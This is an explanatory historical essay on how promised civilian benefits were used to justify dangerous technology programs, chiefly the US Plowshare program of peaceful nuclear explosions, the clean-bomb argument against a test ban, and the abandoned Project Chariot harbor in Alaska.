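# How promised peaceful benefits were used to justify dangerous technology programs

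## What a benefit claim is and how it enters a decision about risk

Governments, companies and scientists have often defended dangerous technologies by promising civilian benefits. From the 1950s on, American and Soviet weapons scientists proposed using nuclear explosives to dig and to extract oil and gas. Biologists have defended experiments that make viruses more transmissible as a way to prepare for pandemics, and heads of AI companies have written that their technology could defeat most diseases. Some of the promised benefits arrived and others did not, and in a few programs the civilian purpose was a cover story for a weapon. Officials had to decide what to fund, what to permit and what to exempt from the rules before anyone could check these promises.

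A peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE) is a nuclear detonation carried out for a stated civilian purpose, and two cases differ in whether that purpose could be met another way. In 1958 a field team for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built American nuclear weapons, chose Cape Thompson in northwest Alaska as a place to blast out a harbor with a series of nuclear explosions, although engineers had other ways to dig one. The AEC gave up the plan, Project Chariot, in 1962 after strong public opposition, and no bomb ever reached the site, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's 2024 fact sheet *Chariot, Alaska, Site*. In Soviet Uzbekistan, a runaway gas well burned for almost three years while crews tried one conventional method after another, and by 1966 they had few left to try. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) recounts that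 on 30 September 1966 Soviet engineers set off a 30-kiloton nuclear explosive (equivalent to 30,000 tons of TNT) deep underground beside the well, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

A *benefit claim* is a statement that a technology will bring a specified civilian good, offered as a reason to fund, permit or exempt it. "Nuclear explosives can move a lot of earth" becomes a benefit claim only when someone uses it to ask for money or a permit.

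Most of the technologies at issue are *dual use*, a term with two meanings. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) distinguish them in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. In American export law, a dual-use item has civil applications as well as military or terrorist ones. In biology, since a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, the term has also covered research that could reasonably yield knowledge or products that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A nuclear explosive fits the export-law meaning. An altered flu virus can fit the biological one even without military involvement, because an experiment that might help with a vaccine might also start an outbreak. Read loosely, either meaning could include even a kitchen knife, so Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest looking for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

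How a benefit claim is used depends on the decision. In a budget decision, officials compare the claimed benefit with other uses of the money. In a permit decision, they weigh it against the risk of a particular project. A *peaceful-purpose exemption* is a clause in a law or treaty that permits an otherwise restricted activity when its stated aim is peaceful. Its drafters weigh benefit against risk once, for a whole class of activities, so later disputes are about whether the aim is peaceful rather than whether the project is worth its risk. It also matters who weighs the benefit against the risk. The US Atomic Energy Commission was a *promoter-regulator*, a body responsible for both advancing a technology and controlling its risks. Until its abolition took effect in 1975, it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear energy, so the same organization made benefit claims and judged them.

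### What a benefit claim has to answer

Anyone who receives a benefit claim can ask how large the good would be, how likely it is, when it would come and who would get it. Two further questions get less attention and often decide the matter: compared with which alternative, and does the good need the dangerous component at all? A simple expression shows how most of these fit together:

net value = p × (B − B_alt) − cost − expected harm

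Here p is the probability that the program delivers, and B is the value of the good if it does. B_alt is the value that the best safer alternative would bring, minus that alternative's cost. The difference B − B_alt is the *counterfactual benefit*, the good that the program would bring beyond the best safer alternative. Cost is what the program itself costs, and expected harm is the sum, over each kind of accident or misuse, of its probability multiplied by its damage.

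In an invented case, a government wants to bring water to a dry province, and engineers propose blasting a channel with a dangerous explosive. The water would be worth $1,000 million. The scheme has an even chance of working, costs $300 million and carries a 1 percent risk of an accident that would do $5,000 million of damage, for an expected harm of $50 million. An ordinary pipeline would bring somewhat less water, worth $900 million, and would also cost $300 million, so B_alt is $600 million. The net value of blasting is then 0.5 × (1,000 − 600) − 300 − 50, or minus $150 million. The water really would be worth $1,000 million, but that is not a reason to choose the explosive.

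Without the pipeline, B_alt would be zero, and the same scheme with the same risks would come out at plus $150 million. The success rate at which blasting breaks even would fall from 87.5 percent to 35 percent. This is why the three years of failed attempts at the Uzbek well matter so much to the case for the bomb, and why arguments over a benefit claim are often about the alternative.

The expression favors the program by assuming that if the blasting fails, the government can still build the pipeline and lose nothing by the delay. If failure uses up the money or time needed to build the pipeline, the result in the example falls from minus $150 million to minus $450 million. B_alt also changes over time. A program that needs fifteen years has to beat the alternatives available fifteen years from now, which is one reason to ask "by when?" The harm term depends on a guess about the probability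 of a rare event. In the version without a pipeline, raising the accident risk from 1 to 4 percent eliminates the whole gain.

A sum of gains and losses does not show who receives the gains and who bears the losses. The nearest village to the proposed Alaskan harbor was Point Hope, an Inupiat village 32 miles away, and local people hunted and fished for their food around Cape Thompson. The people shipping goods through the port would not necessarily have been the ones living with the fallout.

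A *separable benefit* is one that can be had without the dangerous part of the technology. The program without that part is then the safer alternative. Its benefit, B_alt, is close to the full program's benefit, B, so little extra benefit remains to weigh against the expected harm. Promoters have an interest in presenting the benefit and the danger as inseparable. Sometimes they are, so a critic who calls a benefit separable should explain how to get it without the dangerous part.

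### Promises before tests

The expression is only as reliable as its inputs, and the people best placed to estimate p and B usually want to build the technology. They also have to make their estimates early. Research in the sociology of expectations studies how such early promises affect a project before its results are known. In the thesis *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) followed a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the international race for high-definition television. Van Lente argues that statements of expectation protect projects, and that what engineers once said they might do becomes something they have to do. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003), who studied the transplanting of animal organs into people, add that promises matter most when a technology has yet to show any practical value but investors must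 keep paying. They urge scholars to go from "looking into the future to looking at the future", that is, to ask what a forecast does for people now.

A benefit claim can bring in allies. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes this process as partly self-fulfilling. In the summary given in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), promising a technology creates the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Barkett applies this idea to two essays published in 2024 by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, though a close reading of the essays cannot show whether they persuaded anyone. Technologies that worked also needed believers beforehand, so the process does not show that a promise is false. But the money and support behind a promise are weak evidence that it is true, because a promise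 can attract both before it is tested.

A promise can be examined before it is tested in practice. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) observe that a public promise about a technology usually combines the claims that the device will work, that people will take it up, and that it answers a real need. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true. For example, a bomb might dig a usable harbor in a place where there is no demand for one. They also advise asking who is making the promise, to which audience and with what strategic aim, and comparing the public version with what researchers tell each other in journals and laboratories, where colleagues can object.

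### How wrong forecasts are, and why

Ordinary public works offer the best data on how such forecasts turn out. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, built between 1927 and 2013. Rail projects cost on average 40 percent more than planners had estimated and drew 34 percent fewer passengers. Together, these averages mean that rail projects carried roughly half as many passengers for the money as forecast. The errors were no smaller in later decades than in earlier ones.

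In the same data, benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate on average. Denmark's Great Belt bridge ran 45 percent over budget but brought 90 percent more benefit than forecast. The study also measures benefits mainly in the first year of operation, which would understate any that build up slowly. None of these projects was a weapon or a pathogen, so the figures apply to dangerous technologies only by analogy.

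Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, distinguishes two reasons why forecasts consistently favor the project. *Optimism bias* is an honest tendency to expect too many good outcomes and too few problems. In *strategic misrepresentation*, planners deliberately distort the figures to get a project approved. One consultant recalled asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out low, and the engineer answered, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

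The evidence for deliberate distortion comes partly from confessions of this kind and partly from forecasters' failure to improve. Honest forecasters should improve as results come in, but the errors stayed the same size for decades, so Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) rejects optimism as the primary and single cause. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo disputed the premise that experts reliably learn from their own or other people's mistakes. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg later agreed that optimism and deliberate distortion both contribute, and that distortion matters more as the stakes and the political pressure rise. A program that a weapons laboratory needs for its survival would presumably be under high pressure.

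Flyvbjerg and Bester raise a third possible explanation for their data. If officials approve only the projects that look good on paper, they will tend to pick those whose estimates happen to be too favorable. Approved projects would then disappoint on average even if every forecaster were honest, careful and unbiased. In all three cases, someone judging a benefit claim should do much the same thing and lower p and B. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend basing this adjustment on the record of similar finished projects, a method called reference-class forecasting, and having independent auditors check the result. But people planning a nuclear harbor in 1958 could not use this method, because they had no record of earlier nuclear harbors.

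### Sincere aim, self-interest and cover

Both of Flyvbjerg's causes concern promoters who do want to build the railway. With dangerous technologies, the stated project may also be a pretense. A promised benefit can therefore play one of three roles in a program. It may be a *sincere aim*, which optimistic promoters can exaggerate without being dishonest. It may serve *institutional self-interest*, when an organization promotes the benefit because it needs budgets, staff or public goodwill. The civilian benefit may still be a real goal, but the organization has a motive to exaggerate it. Or the promise may be *cover*, a civilian purpose stated to hide a military one.

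The table sets out what one would expect to find in each case.

| Relation | Private papers | Budget | Conduct when the benefit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere aim | The same hopes as in public, with the same doubts | Money for testing the civilian use and comparing other methods | Promoters stop, or pursue the same good by other means |
| Institutional self-interest | Lower estimates than in public, and worry about funding or staff | Steady support for the organization, whatever the application | Promoters keep the technology and look for a new use |
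| Cover | A military purpose | Little for civilian users, much for military work | Little changes, because the military work was the point |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Promoters who carry on after a failure may be protecting their jobs, but they may also sincerely keep investing in a failing project because they have already invested so much. Flyvbjerg lists this as a separate bias, escalation of commitment. Timing can also mislead. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus added a statement of its public-health purpose late in revising their 2005 paper. They may have been looking for a justification under pressure, or they may only have written down what had seemed too obvious to mention. More than one of these relations can also hold at once. A physicist can believe in nuclear excavation while the laboratory's director values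 it for keeping the laboratory open, and both can work for a government that likes it because it sounds peaceful.

A promoter's motive also does not settle a program's value. A laboratory can put out a gas fire even if its main concern is its budget, and it can sincerely spend years on a harbor that nobody needs. Motive does affect how far an outsider should trust the promoter's own figures for p and B, and whether more information would help. If the promoter is honestly optimistic, better forecasting methods can correct the figures. If the promoter is exaggerating, correcting them takes an auditor with access to the private estimates. Neither helps much when the promised benefit is cover for another purpose, because the forecast was never the reason for the program, and the papers that would prove this tend to stay secret until an inspection, a defector or a change of government brings them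 out.

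## 1953 to 1958: The peaceful bomb as an argument against a test ban

Many of the private papers behind the American program of peaceful nuclear explosions are now open, including White House memos and notes on the AEC's closed meetings. Comparing them with what officials told the public helps assess the common accusation that weapons scientists invented the peaceful bomb so they could keep testing weapons.

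### Atoms for Peace

An earlier and broader promise of civilian benefits did not involve explosives. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December, President Dwight D. Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it in farming and medicine, and to make electricity for countries short of power.

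Meanwhile the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to about 18,700 in 1960, according to Barletta's *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics* (2001). American factories could make 140 nuclear weapons a year when Eisenhower took office and more than 7,000 by the end of his second term.

Some officials saw a connection between the promise and the buildup. Barletta quotes a secret 1955 report on the psychological side of American foreign policy. According to the report, reliance on nuclear weapons was losing the country goodwill, and Atoms for Peace had reduced the loss by drawing attention away from the image of "a United States bent on nuclear holocaust". The report also concluded that ordinary fuels would meet the demand for electricity for many years, so "there is really no great urgency about nuclear power as such". In terms of the expression for net value, the best safer alternative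 was already good, so the counterfactual benefit of nuclear electricity was small for the time being.

This insider's judgment dates from two years after the speech, so it is better evidence of why officials valued the program by 1955 than of why Eisenhower started it. Officials also expected other countries to get nuclear technology with or without American help, and hoped to slow and steer its spread. Atoms for Peace was not strictly a cover, because massive nuclear retaliation was Eisenhower's declared policy. Some of the promised help arrived. Between 1954 and 1958 the United States signed 22 cooperation agreements and offered $350,000 toward each research reactor, and governments released a lot of previously secret technical information at conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958.

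### From the Suez Canal to Plowshare

Scientists had discussed constructive uses for nuclear explosions before the first bomb went off, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, an official history. Soon after the war, the physicist John Wheeler suggested exploding bombs underwater to make radioactive isotopes. These ideas became a program at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, had helped found the laboratory in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos.

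After Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, a small group of Livermore scientists met that fall to consider blasting another canal "through friendly territory", as Teller and three colleagues later recalled. Accounts differ on who took the idea to Washington. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* credits Harold Brown, a young physicist and later the laboratory's director, with proposing a symposium to the AEC in the summer of 1956. The Department of Energy's history credits Herbert York, the director at the time, with a proposal in November. Both could be right, if York formally submitted what Brown had suggested. Neither account mentions a test ban as a motive, though both come from the institutions that ran the program.

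The AEC approved the meeting on 26 November 1956. In February 1957, scientists from the three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, met privately and presented 24 papers on digging, generating power and making isotopes. They had little evidence to work from, because the United States had not yet contained a nuclear explosion underground.

Companies would eventually need access to the explosives, but the designs were too similar to those of weapons for the AEC to declassify them, so it ran the whole program at the "Secret" level. The AEC approved the program on 27 June 1957 and placed it in its Division of Military Application, which was responsible for weapons.

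This decision exposed a weakness in the later argument for exempting peaceful explosions from a test ban. If a peaceful device was so similar to a bomb that its design had to stay secret, a foreign inspector could not easily check that it wasn't a bomb.

On 19 September 1957, Livermore set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton weapons test 900 feet below the surface in Nevada. It was the first American nuclear explosion contained underground, and it left a column of broken rock, which suggested that such explosions could be used in mining and oil extraction. Livermore scientists cited the result in urging the AEC to expand the peaceful program, and the AEC increased the program's budget.

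The AEC publicly announced the program on 6 June 1958 under the name Plowshare, from the biblical line about beating swords into plowshares. The Nevada National Security Site (2023) describes Plowshare as research into whether industrial uses of nuclear explosives were technically and economically feasible. The announcement came less than four weeks before experts from East and West were due to meet in Geneva, on 1 July, to study how to detect violations of a test ban.

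### The promise of a clean bomb

Pressure for a ban had been building since 1954, when fallout from the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo spread across the Marshall Islands. The test set off protests around the world against atmospheric testing (Alvarez, 2015). By the spring of 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling was asking to see Eisenhower about stopping the tests, protesters were sailing a ship toward the Pacific test site, and fourteen plaintiffs from four countries were suing in federal court. Fallout was the main public objection, so supporters of testing had good reason to promise bombs that produced less of it.

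In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion ignites fusion fuel. Fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, produces most of the long-lived radioactive debris. A *clean device* reduces this debris by getting most of its energy from fusion. On 24 June 1957 Teller went to the White House with Ernest Lawrence, who headed the parent laboratory in Berkeley, and the Livermore physicist Mark Mills. According to Barletta, Teller told Eisenhower that partly clean weapons already existed and that the laboratories could make entirely clean ones in six or seven years if testing continued.

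The public heard a stronger version. The *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Gregg Herken's history of the bomb's designers, record that Teller and Lawrence told reporters about weapons that were 96 percent "pure". Two days after the meeting, Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. If 96 percent pure means that fission supplies 4 percent of the energy, a 5-megaton bomb would still produce as much fission debris as a 200-kiloton fission bomb, or about thirteen times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

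A clean bomb would also weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, York calculated in correspondence with the AEC in October 1956 and July 1957. And fusion releases fast neutrons, which make the surrounding soil, air and water radioactive even if the bomb leaves no fission debris. Designers thought of absorbing the neutrons with boron. But the boron could capture them only after a hydrogen-rich plastic had slowed them down, and the plastic produced radioactive carbon in the explosion. "So you're back where you started from," one Livermore designer told Herken. Meanwhile, Livermore was developing a small, light missile warhead that would produce far more fallout than existing designs.

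Near the end of the White House meeting, Eisenhower suggested that the United States might share clean-bomb technology with "the other fellow", the Soviet Union. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this was not a good idea. His request shows that the humanitarian aim had limits, because sparing the world from fallout required cleaner Soviet bombs as much as cleaner American ones. Teller may have thought the designs too valuable to give away.

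The promised date for a clean explosive kept slipping. In a 1963 lecture, Teller said that explosives clean enough for people to enter a fresh crater immediately did not yet exist but needed "only a few more years". Barletta notes that Plowshare still had no radiation-free explosive fourteen years after the White House meeting. The armed forces had never shown much interest in one.

The peaceful program had a real need for cleaner explosives, because nobody could use a harbor full of fallout. Developing them required more tests, so a test ban would prevent nuclear harbors from being built. This argument is sound if the harbor can be dug only with a nuclear explosive. Where ordinary machinery could dig it, the benefit did not depend on testing.

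### The Morse memos

On 20 January 1958 Captain John H. Morse Jr., an assistant to AEC chairman Lewis Strauss, sent F. M. Dearborn, a special assistant to Eisenhower, a paper on how to defend nuclear testing. *Reasons for Further Nuclear Testing* (Morse, 1958) argues that the official justifications were failing. An annex lists six of them with the replies they drew. Morse said that not all of the replies reflected his own views.

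| Justification already in use | Reply it drew |
|---|---|
| Tests keep the United States superior | Both sides can already destroy each other |
| Past tests brought progress | Progress toward more destruction |
| Tests develop defensive weapons | Any weapon is defensive if used that way |
| Tests develop weapons that hit only military targets | The military shows no interest in restraint |
| Tests keep the laboratories and their scientists | Many people do not believe it, and many who do are indifferent |
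| Tests do little harm and help to avoid war | The scientists who say so work for the AEC, which has a stake in testing |

The fifth entry is an unusually direct statement of institutional self-interest. Officials already gave keeping the laboratories open as a reason, and Morse wanted it replaced because it did not persuade people.

The replacements appealed to everyone's self-interest, to morality, and to political and military needs. Most of them concerned clean and small weapons, which Morse thought would limit the damage of a war. In one paragraph on civilian uses, Morse wrote that if explosives became small and clean enough, "nuclear dynamite will become commonplace", easier and quicker to use than conventional explosives and perhaps eventually cheaper. A test ban would prevent that. Morse admitted that people laughed at the idea but expected them to change their minds.

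Over the next few weeks the peaceful uses became more prominent. On 3 February Morse (1958) told Dearborn that the appeal should rest on three aims of almost equal importance: less radioactive debris, a lower risk that limited wars would spread, and the full development of peaceful explosives. Morse added that the approach "offers our only means of continuing tests". On 14 February Dearborn (1958) sent Eisenhower a revised version in a *Memorandum to the President*, which now listed "To develop peaceful applications" as a separate numbered reason.

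Under the plan, Eisenhower would announce at the United Nations that the United States would make only clean weapons once testing made this possible, and he would offer to share the principles with the Soviet Union. Dearborn hoped the plan would "regain the initiative" as Atoms for Peace had done. If the Soviets objected, they would look like the greater danger to humanity.

These memos seem at least partly sincere. Morse called the new reasons the "true justifications", argued at length that clean weapons would save lives, and warned that the Defense Department and possibly the AEC would oppose giving them priority. He probably would not have proposed a costly change in the weapons program if he had wanted only a slogan. But he chose and arranged the reasons for their effect on an audience, and measured success by whether testing continued.

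The plan fits other decisions of that spring. *Notes from USAEC Meetings (Minutes)*, a set of extracts from the Commission's files, shows that on 28 February the AEC approved a clean-bomb test for observers from the United Nations. According to Herken, the planned device weighed ten tons. Livermore scientists meant to surround it with lead and paraffin shields to absorb neutrons before they made the sea radioactive. A weapon used in war would have had no such shields, so the demonstration would have understated how much radioactivity a clean bomb would produce.

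On 9 April the commissioners discussed the non-military uses of nuclear devices. Willard Libby, a chemist on the Commission, said that a disarmament agreement might soon confine weapons tests to underground sites, and urged more underground testing to gain experience. At the same meeting the Commission broadened Plowshare and raised its funding for the next fiscal year to $4 million. The extracts do not establish that one decision caused the other. A week later General Alfred Starbird, whose division ran both weapons testing and Plowshare, agreed that the underground tests were urgent but said that the AEC should not appear to be hurrying them because of a possible agreement.

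### Did the laboratories invent Plowshare to save testing?

Barletta argues that the weapons laboratories "invented" the rationale of peaceful nuclear explosions and marketed it to thwart a test ban, although the paper's abstract makes the weaker claim that this was part of the motive. The best evidence comes from after the Plowshare program was founded. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing on 31 October 1958, and a once-secret government history, which Barletta quotes, describes Livermore's staff as "fighting desperately for future nuclear device testing", with Plowshare as one possible way to continue it. Teller argued that any test ban should permit peaceful explosions. Soviet officials replied that nobody could tell these from weapons tests without intrusive inspections.

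According to the same history, it would have been "very simple" to test weapons under the guise of Plowshare, and people in the laboratories considered it improper to admit this. This does not show that anyone did so. In 1957 and 1958 Plowshare had not yet exploded a nuclear device, so the evidence from these years shows only that the program offered an opportunity for cover.

Strauss is often quoted as saying that Plowshare would draw attention to peaceful applications and so produce a "climate of world opinion" in which the United States could more easily develop and test weapons. The attribution is unverified. The usual citation is to page 529 of *Atoms for Peace and War* (1989), a history of the AEC by Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl. It leads to no primary source, so the words may be Strauss's own, a staff member's or the historians' summary. The quotation adds little to the evidence,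 because the Morse and Dearborn memos make much the same argument, and their dates and authorship are clear.

The timing of those memos, however, counts against the idea that the program began as a tactic. The AEC approved Plowshare seven months before Morse wrote. If the laboratories had devised the peaceful bomb as an argument against a test ban, it should have been among the justifications in use by January 1958. Morse, who worked for Strauss and was well placed to know them, listed six, and none mentions it. Secrecy could partly explain the omission, since officials could not easily advertise a program they had not announced. But they could have used the argument inside the government, and Morse expected people to laugh at it even there.

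There is also good evidence that the scientists believed in the peaceful uses. They produced two dozen papers at the closed meeting in February 1957, where they had no public to impress. Teller and Strauss talked privately about clearing smog from Los Angeles by blasting a hole in the surrounding mountains, which sounds more like enthusiasm than calculation. *Non-Military Uses of Nuclear Explosives* (Brown, 1958) described power production, mining and harbors for general readers. David Lombard's *Plowshare* went further, calling thermonuclear explosives the key to a "new, cheap, and almost inexhaustible source of energy", with enough fuel in the sea and air to last for millions of years.

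Teller's interest also outlasted the crisis over testing. A 1963 treaty left the weapons laboratories free to test underground, so they no longer needed the promise of peaceful explosions to protect their main work. Teller and three colleagues still published a textbook on constructive uses of nuclear explosives in 1968. By then they had careers and reputations invested in the subject, so their persistence is only moderate evidence of what they had believed in 1957.

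Plowshare was probably more useful to Livermore as a reason to keep testing than as a source of funds. By 1958 the laboratory had 3,000 employees and a budget of $55 million, and it had won work on the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Plowshare had only $4 million, not all of which went to Livermore. A test ban threatened the much larger weapons program.

Most likely, Livermore scientists started Plowshare because they thought it would work, and they and their allies in Washington then found it useful as an argument against a test ban. Sincere belief and institutional self-interest reinforced each other. A physicist who expected nuclear canals to benefit humanity could oppose a ban with a clear conscience, and had less reason to ask whether the canals were worth digging.

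The argument did not prevent the moratorium of October 1958. Barletta believes that talk of clean bombs later helped to avert a complete ban, but disputes over inspection were also an obstacle, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. During the moratorium, Plowshare's staff could plan harbors and canals and test their methods with chemical explosives, but could not set off nuclear ones.

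## 1958 to 1970: Nuclear explosives for harbors and canals

Digging seemed the closest to practical of all the peaceful uses on Livermore's list. Three weeks before the moratorium began, Teller sent the AEC a program that included a channel through a Pacific reef, two harbors in Alaska and a canal across the Alaskan peninsula, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

### How a buried explosion digs a crater

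A nuclear charge that goes off underground melts and vaporizes the rock around it, then sends out a shock wave that crushes rock farther away. When the wave reaches the surface, it reflects and pulls the top layers loose, and they fly upward. Hot gas trapped below lifts the loosened rock further and escapes through the cracks. *Nuclear Excavation 1963*, a set of papers for highway engineers, reports that at the depth that makes the largest crater, about half of the broken rock lands outside the hole and the rest falls back in (Nordyke, Circeo and colleagues, 1964).

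The size of the crater depends heavily on how deep the charge is buried. A 1.2-kiloton weapon set off just above the Nevada desert left a hole 21 feet deep, because most of its energy went into the air. A weapon of the same yield buried 67 feet down left a hole 90 feet deep and more than three times as wide as the first. But if the charge is too deep, the explosion can't throw the rock clear and the crater is smaller. Livermore planned to bury one-kiloton charges about 160 feet deep and one-megaton charges about 1,220 feet deep.

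Burial depth also affects how much radioactivity escapes. Nordyke and colleagues estimated that in desert soil, a charge buried at the depth that produces the deepest crater releases about 25 percent of its radioactivity. A charge buried somewhat deeper, at the depth that produces the widest crater, releases about 2 percent. A charge buried deep enough to contain all its radioactivity, like the Rainier test of 1957, throws out little or no rock. Designers could therefore reduce the fallout with cleaner explosives and deeper burial, but any explosion that opened a crater would still release some radioactivity.

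To predict large craters from small ones, Livermore needed a scaling rule. If only energy mattered, the width of a crater would grow with the cube root of the yield. Gravity and the strength of the ground hold large craters back a little. Nordyke (1961), in *On Cratering*, compared craters from chemical charges of 256 pounds, 40,000 pounds and a million pounds, and found that both width and depth fitted a slightly weaker rule:

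crater width = width for 1 kiloton × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4)

Doubling the yield makes the crater wider and deeper by a factor of 2^(1/3.4), or about 23 percent. Its volume therefore grows by a factor of 1.23³, or roughly 1.85, so on physics alone, large charges dig slightly less per unit of energy than small ones.

### Why large charges looked cheap

The savings came from the price of the explosive, which hardly rose with its yield. The AEC told industry that it could make and fire a fission device of a few tens of kilotons for about $750,000, and a mostly fusion device of up to 5 megatons for about $1 million. By 1970 the projected charges had fallen to about $500,000 for 200 kilotons and $600,000 for 2,000 kilotons, according to Toman's *Summary of Nuclear-Excavation Applications*. A customer would pay a fifth more for ten times the energy, enough by the scaling rule to dig between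 seven and eight times the volume.

In 1960, Gerald Johnson, an associate director at Livermore, published estimates of the total cost of craters in dry desert soil, including the explosive, the hole for it and the operation. The estimates appear again in his 1963 article in *Excavation with Nuclear Explosives*.

| Yield | Explosive | Total cost | Volume (cubic yards) | Cost per cubic yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
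| 1 kt | $500,000 | $1.1 million | 210,000 | $5.25 |
| 10 kt | $500,000 | $1.4 million | 1.6 million | $0.88 |
| 100 kt | $750,000 | $2.05 million | 12 million | $0.17 |
| 1,000 kt | $1 million | $3.6 million | 96 million | $0.04 |

By Nordyke's figures, ordinary digging cost between 50 cents and $5 a cubic yard. At those prices, a one-kiloton explosion offered no savings, while a megaton explosion looked at least ten times cheaper than machinery. Nordyke put the cost of a megaton explosion at "about a penny a cubic yard", but that figure covered only the explosive.

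There are several reasons to discount these numbers. A crater is usually larger than the hole an engineer needs, as Nordyke acknowledged, so even at a low price per yard a customer can pay for a lot of unwanted digging. The AEC's charges covered making and firing a device, and did not obviously include the years of testing needed to develop a cleaner one. By 1963 the predicted volumes had also turned out to be double the actual ones. Johnson thought this made little economic difference, because a customer could double the yield for almost no extra money. He was right about the price of the explosive, but doubling the yield also shakes the ground harder and, with the same design, produces more radioactivity. The economics favored the largest explosions, which nobody had tried and which would cause the most disturbance to people nearby.

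### Project Chariot

Chariot, the proposed harbor at Cape Thompson in Alaska, was the first project the AEC seriously considered. In a 1960 magazine article, Teller described setting off two one-megaton bombs and four 100-kiloton bombs in a chain, according to Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024). Together they would have released 2.4 megatons, about 160 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. But by mid-1959 Livermore had already reduced the plan to one 100-kiloton charge for the harbor and four 20-kiloton charges for the entrance channel. In November 1960 the main charge was increased to 200 kilotons, which brought the total to 280.

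Teller toured Alaska to promote the harbor. In June 1959 an Anchorage newspaper reported that he had told Alaskans to "drop us a card" if their mountain was "not in the right place." The commercial argument was that a port would let Alaska export coal from the north of the state, but the sea at Cape Thompson was frozen for nine months of the year. The coal lay far away, beyond a mountain range, and people living nearby pointed out that only dog teams could reach it. Many Alaskan politicians and newspaper editors welcomed the project anyway, but business leaders could see no profit in it.

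The harbor's benefit, B in the expression for net value, was close to zero because hardly anyone would use it, so the low price of nuclear digging could not make it worth building.

Chariot's promoters then changed the benefit they claimed. *Plowshare Program Peaceful Uses for Nuclear Explosives*, a Livermore report written before the first Plowshare explosion, describes the harbor as "the result of an experiment" on cratering. Teller likewise promised in a magazine article the knowledge to create "a harbor wherever one is needed". The new claim was easier to defend but harder to test, since the benefit now lay in unnamed future harbors. If the purpose was to learn about craters, the AEC could do much of that at its test site in Nevada, so blasting in Alaska would have added little benefit.

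#### Point Hope

According to *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023), officials repeatedly called the site "a barren wasteland" far from anyone's home, but the Inupiat of Point Hope hunted caribou there. They knew what fallout from the 1954 Bravo test had done to people in the Marshall Islands. They set up a village council, wrote letters about the radiation and questioned the AEC's right to use the land. At a meeting in March 1960, Kitty Kinneeveauk told the AEC's representatives, "I'm pretty sure you don't like to see your homeland blasted" by outsiders.

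AEC officials wrote that, even with considerable efforts to limit radiation, it might be right to expose the public to "some additional risk". This is less outrageous than it sounds, because many public works impose some risk on people nearby. But the people who would have borne this risk had not agreed to it and had no use for the harbor.

#### The biologists

Biologists at the University of Alaska objected that the AEC had no plan to study the ecology of the proposed blast site. In 1959 they and other early critics got the AEC to pay for such a study. Johnson describes the study as a basic part of the experiment from the start, meant to record conditions before the explosion and "to assure that the experiment could be safely conducted". By either account, the AEC did not commission the research to decide whether Chariot was a good idea.

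A committee led by John Wolfe, an ecologist in the AEC's own Division of Biology and Medicine, supervised the work. The work took three seasons, cost several million dollars, and produced 42 studies in a 1,200-page volume. Pell notes that people often consider the volume the first environmental impact statement, which Congress required for major federal projects several years later.

The researchers found that the plants and animals around Cape Thompson were already unusually radioactive, although nobody had exploded a bomb nearby. Fallout from tests around the world was settling on the tundra. Lichens captured and held it efficiently, caribou ate the lichens, and the Inupiat ate the caribou. By the time of the study, the local people had worrying amounts of radioactivity in their bodies.

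This finding undermined the idea that a remote site was safe. Few people lived near Cape Thompson, but they depended on a food chain that concentrated fallout. An estimate based only on how much fallout would land on the ground would have missed most of the problem. A study the AEC had funded as part of Chariot gave the project's opponents their best evidence, and some of the scientists working under AEC contract came to oppose the blast themselves. In 1960 biologists from the university joined conservationists in founding the Alaska Conservation Society, which coordinated opposition with Inupiat groups.

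However, the committee concluded in its report, which Johnson quotes, that the chance of ecological harm from the final design, including harm to the Inupiat and their food, "appears exceedingly remote". It added that only experimentation could resolve some of the remaining uncertainties, which meant that some of the risks to local people could be learned only by setting off the explosion.

The committee and the villagers disagreed partly because they were considering different questions. Nobody disputed that fallout passed from lichen to caribou to people. The committee was judging how likely a fairly small, deeply buried explosion was to cause serious harm, and it may have been right that the chance was low. The villagers could accept that estimate and still ask why they should take any risk for a harbor with no customers. The 42 studies show that the AEC had started planning without knowing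 how fallout reached the people nearby, though they do not prove that Chariot would have hurt anyone.

The AEC put the project on hold in 1962. According to Johnson, it had been "overtaken by events", because Nevada experiments had supplied or soon would supply much of the technical data. The main exception was data on the explosion's ecological effects, which scientists could get only by blasting Cape Thompson. Distillations credits residents and skeptical scientists with halting the project. Both accounts are probably partly true, since the Nevada tests gave the AEC a way to drop an unpopular project without admitting that its critics had a point.

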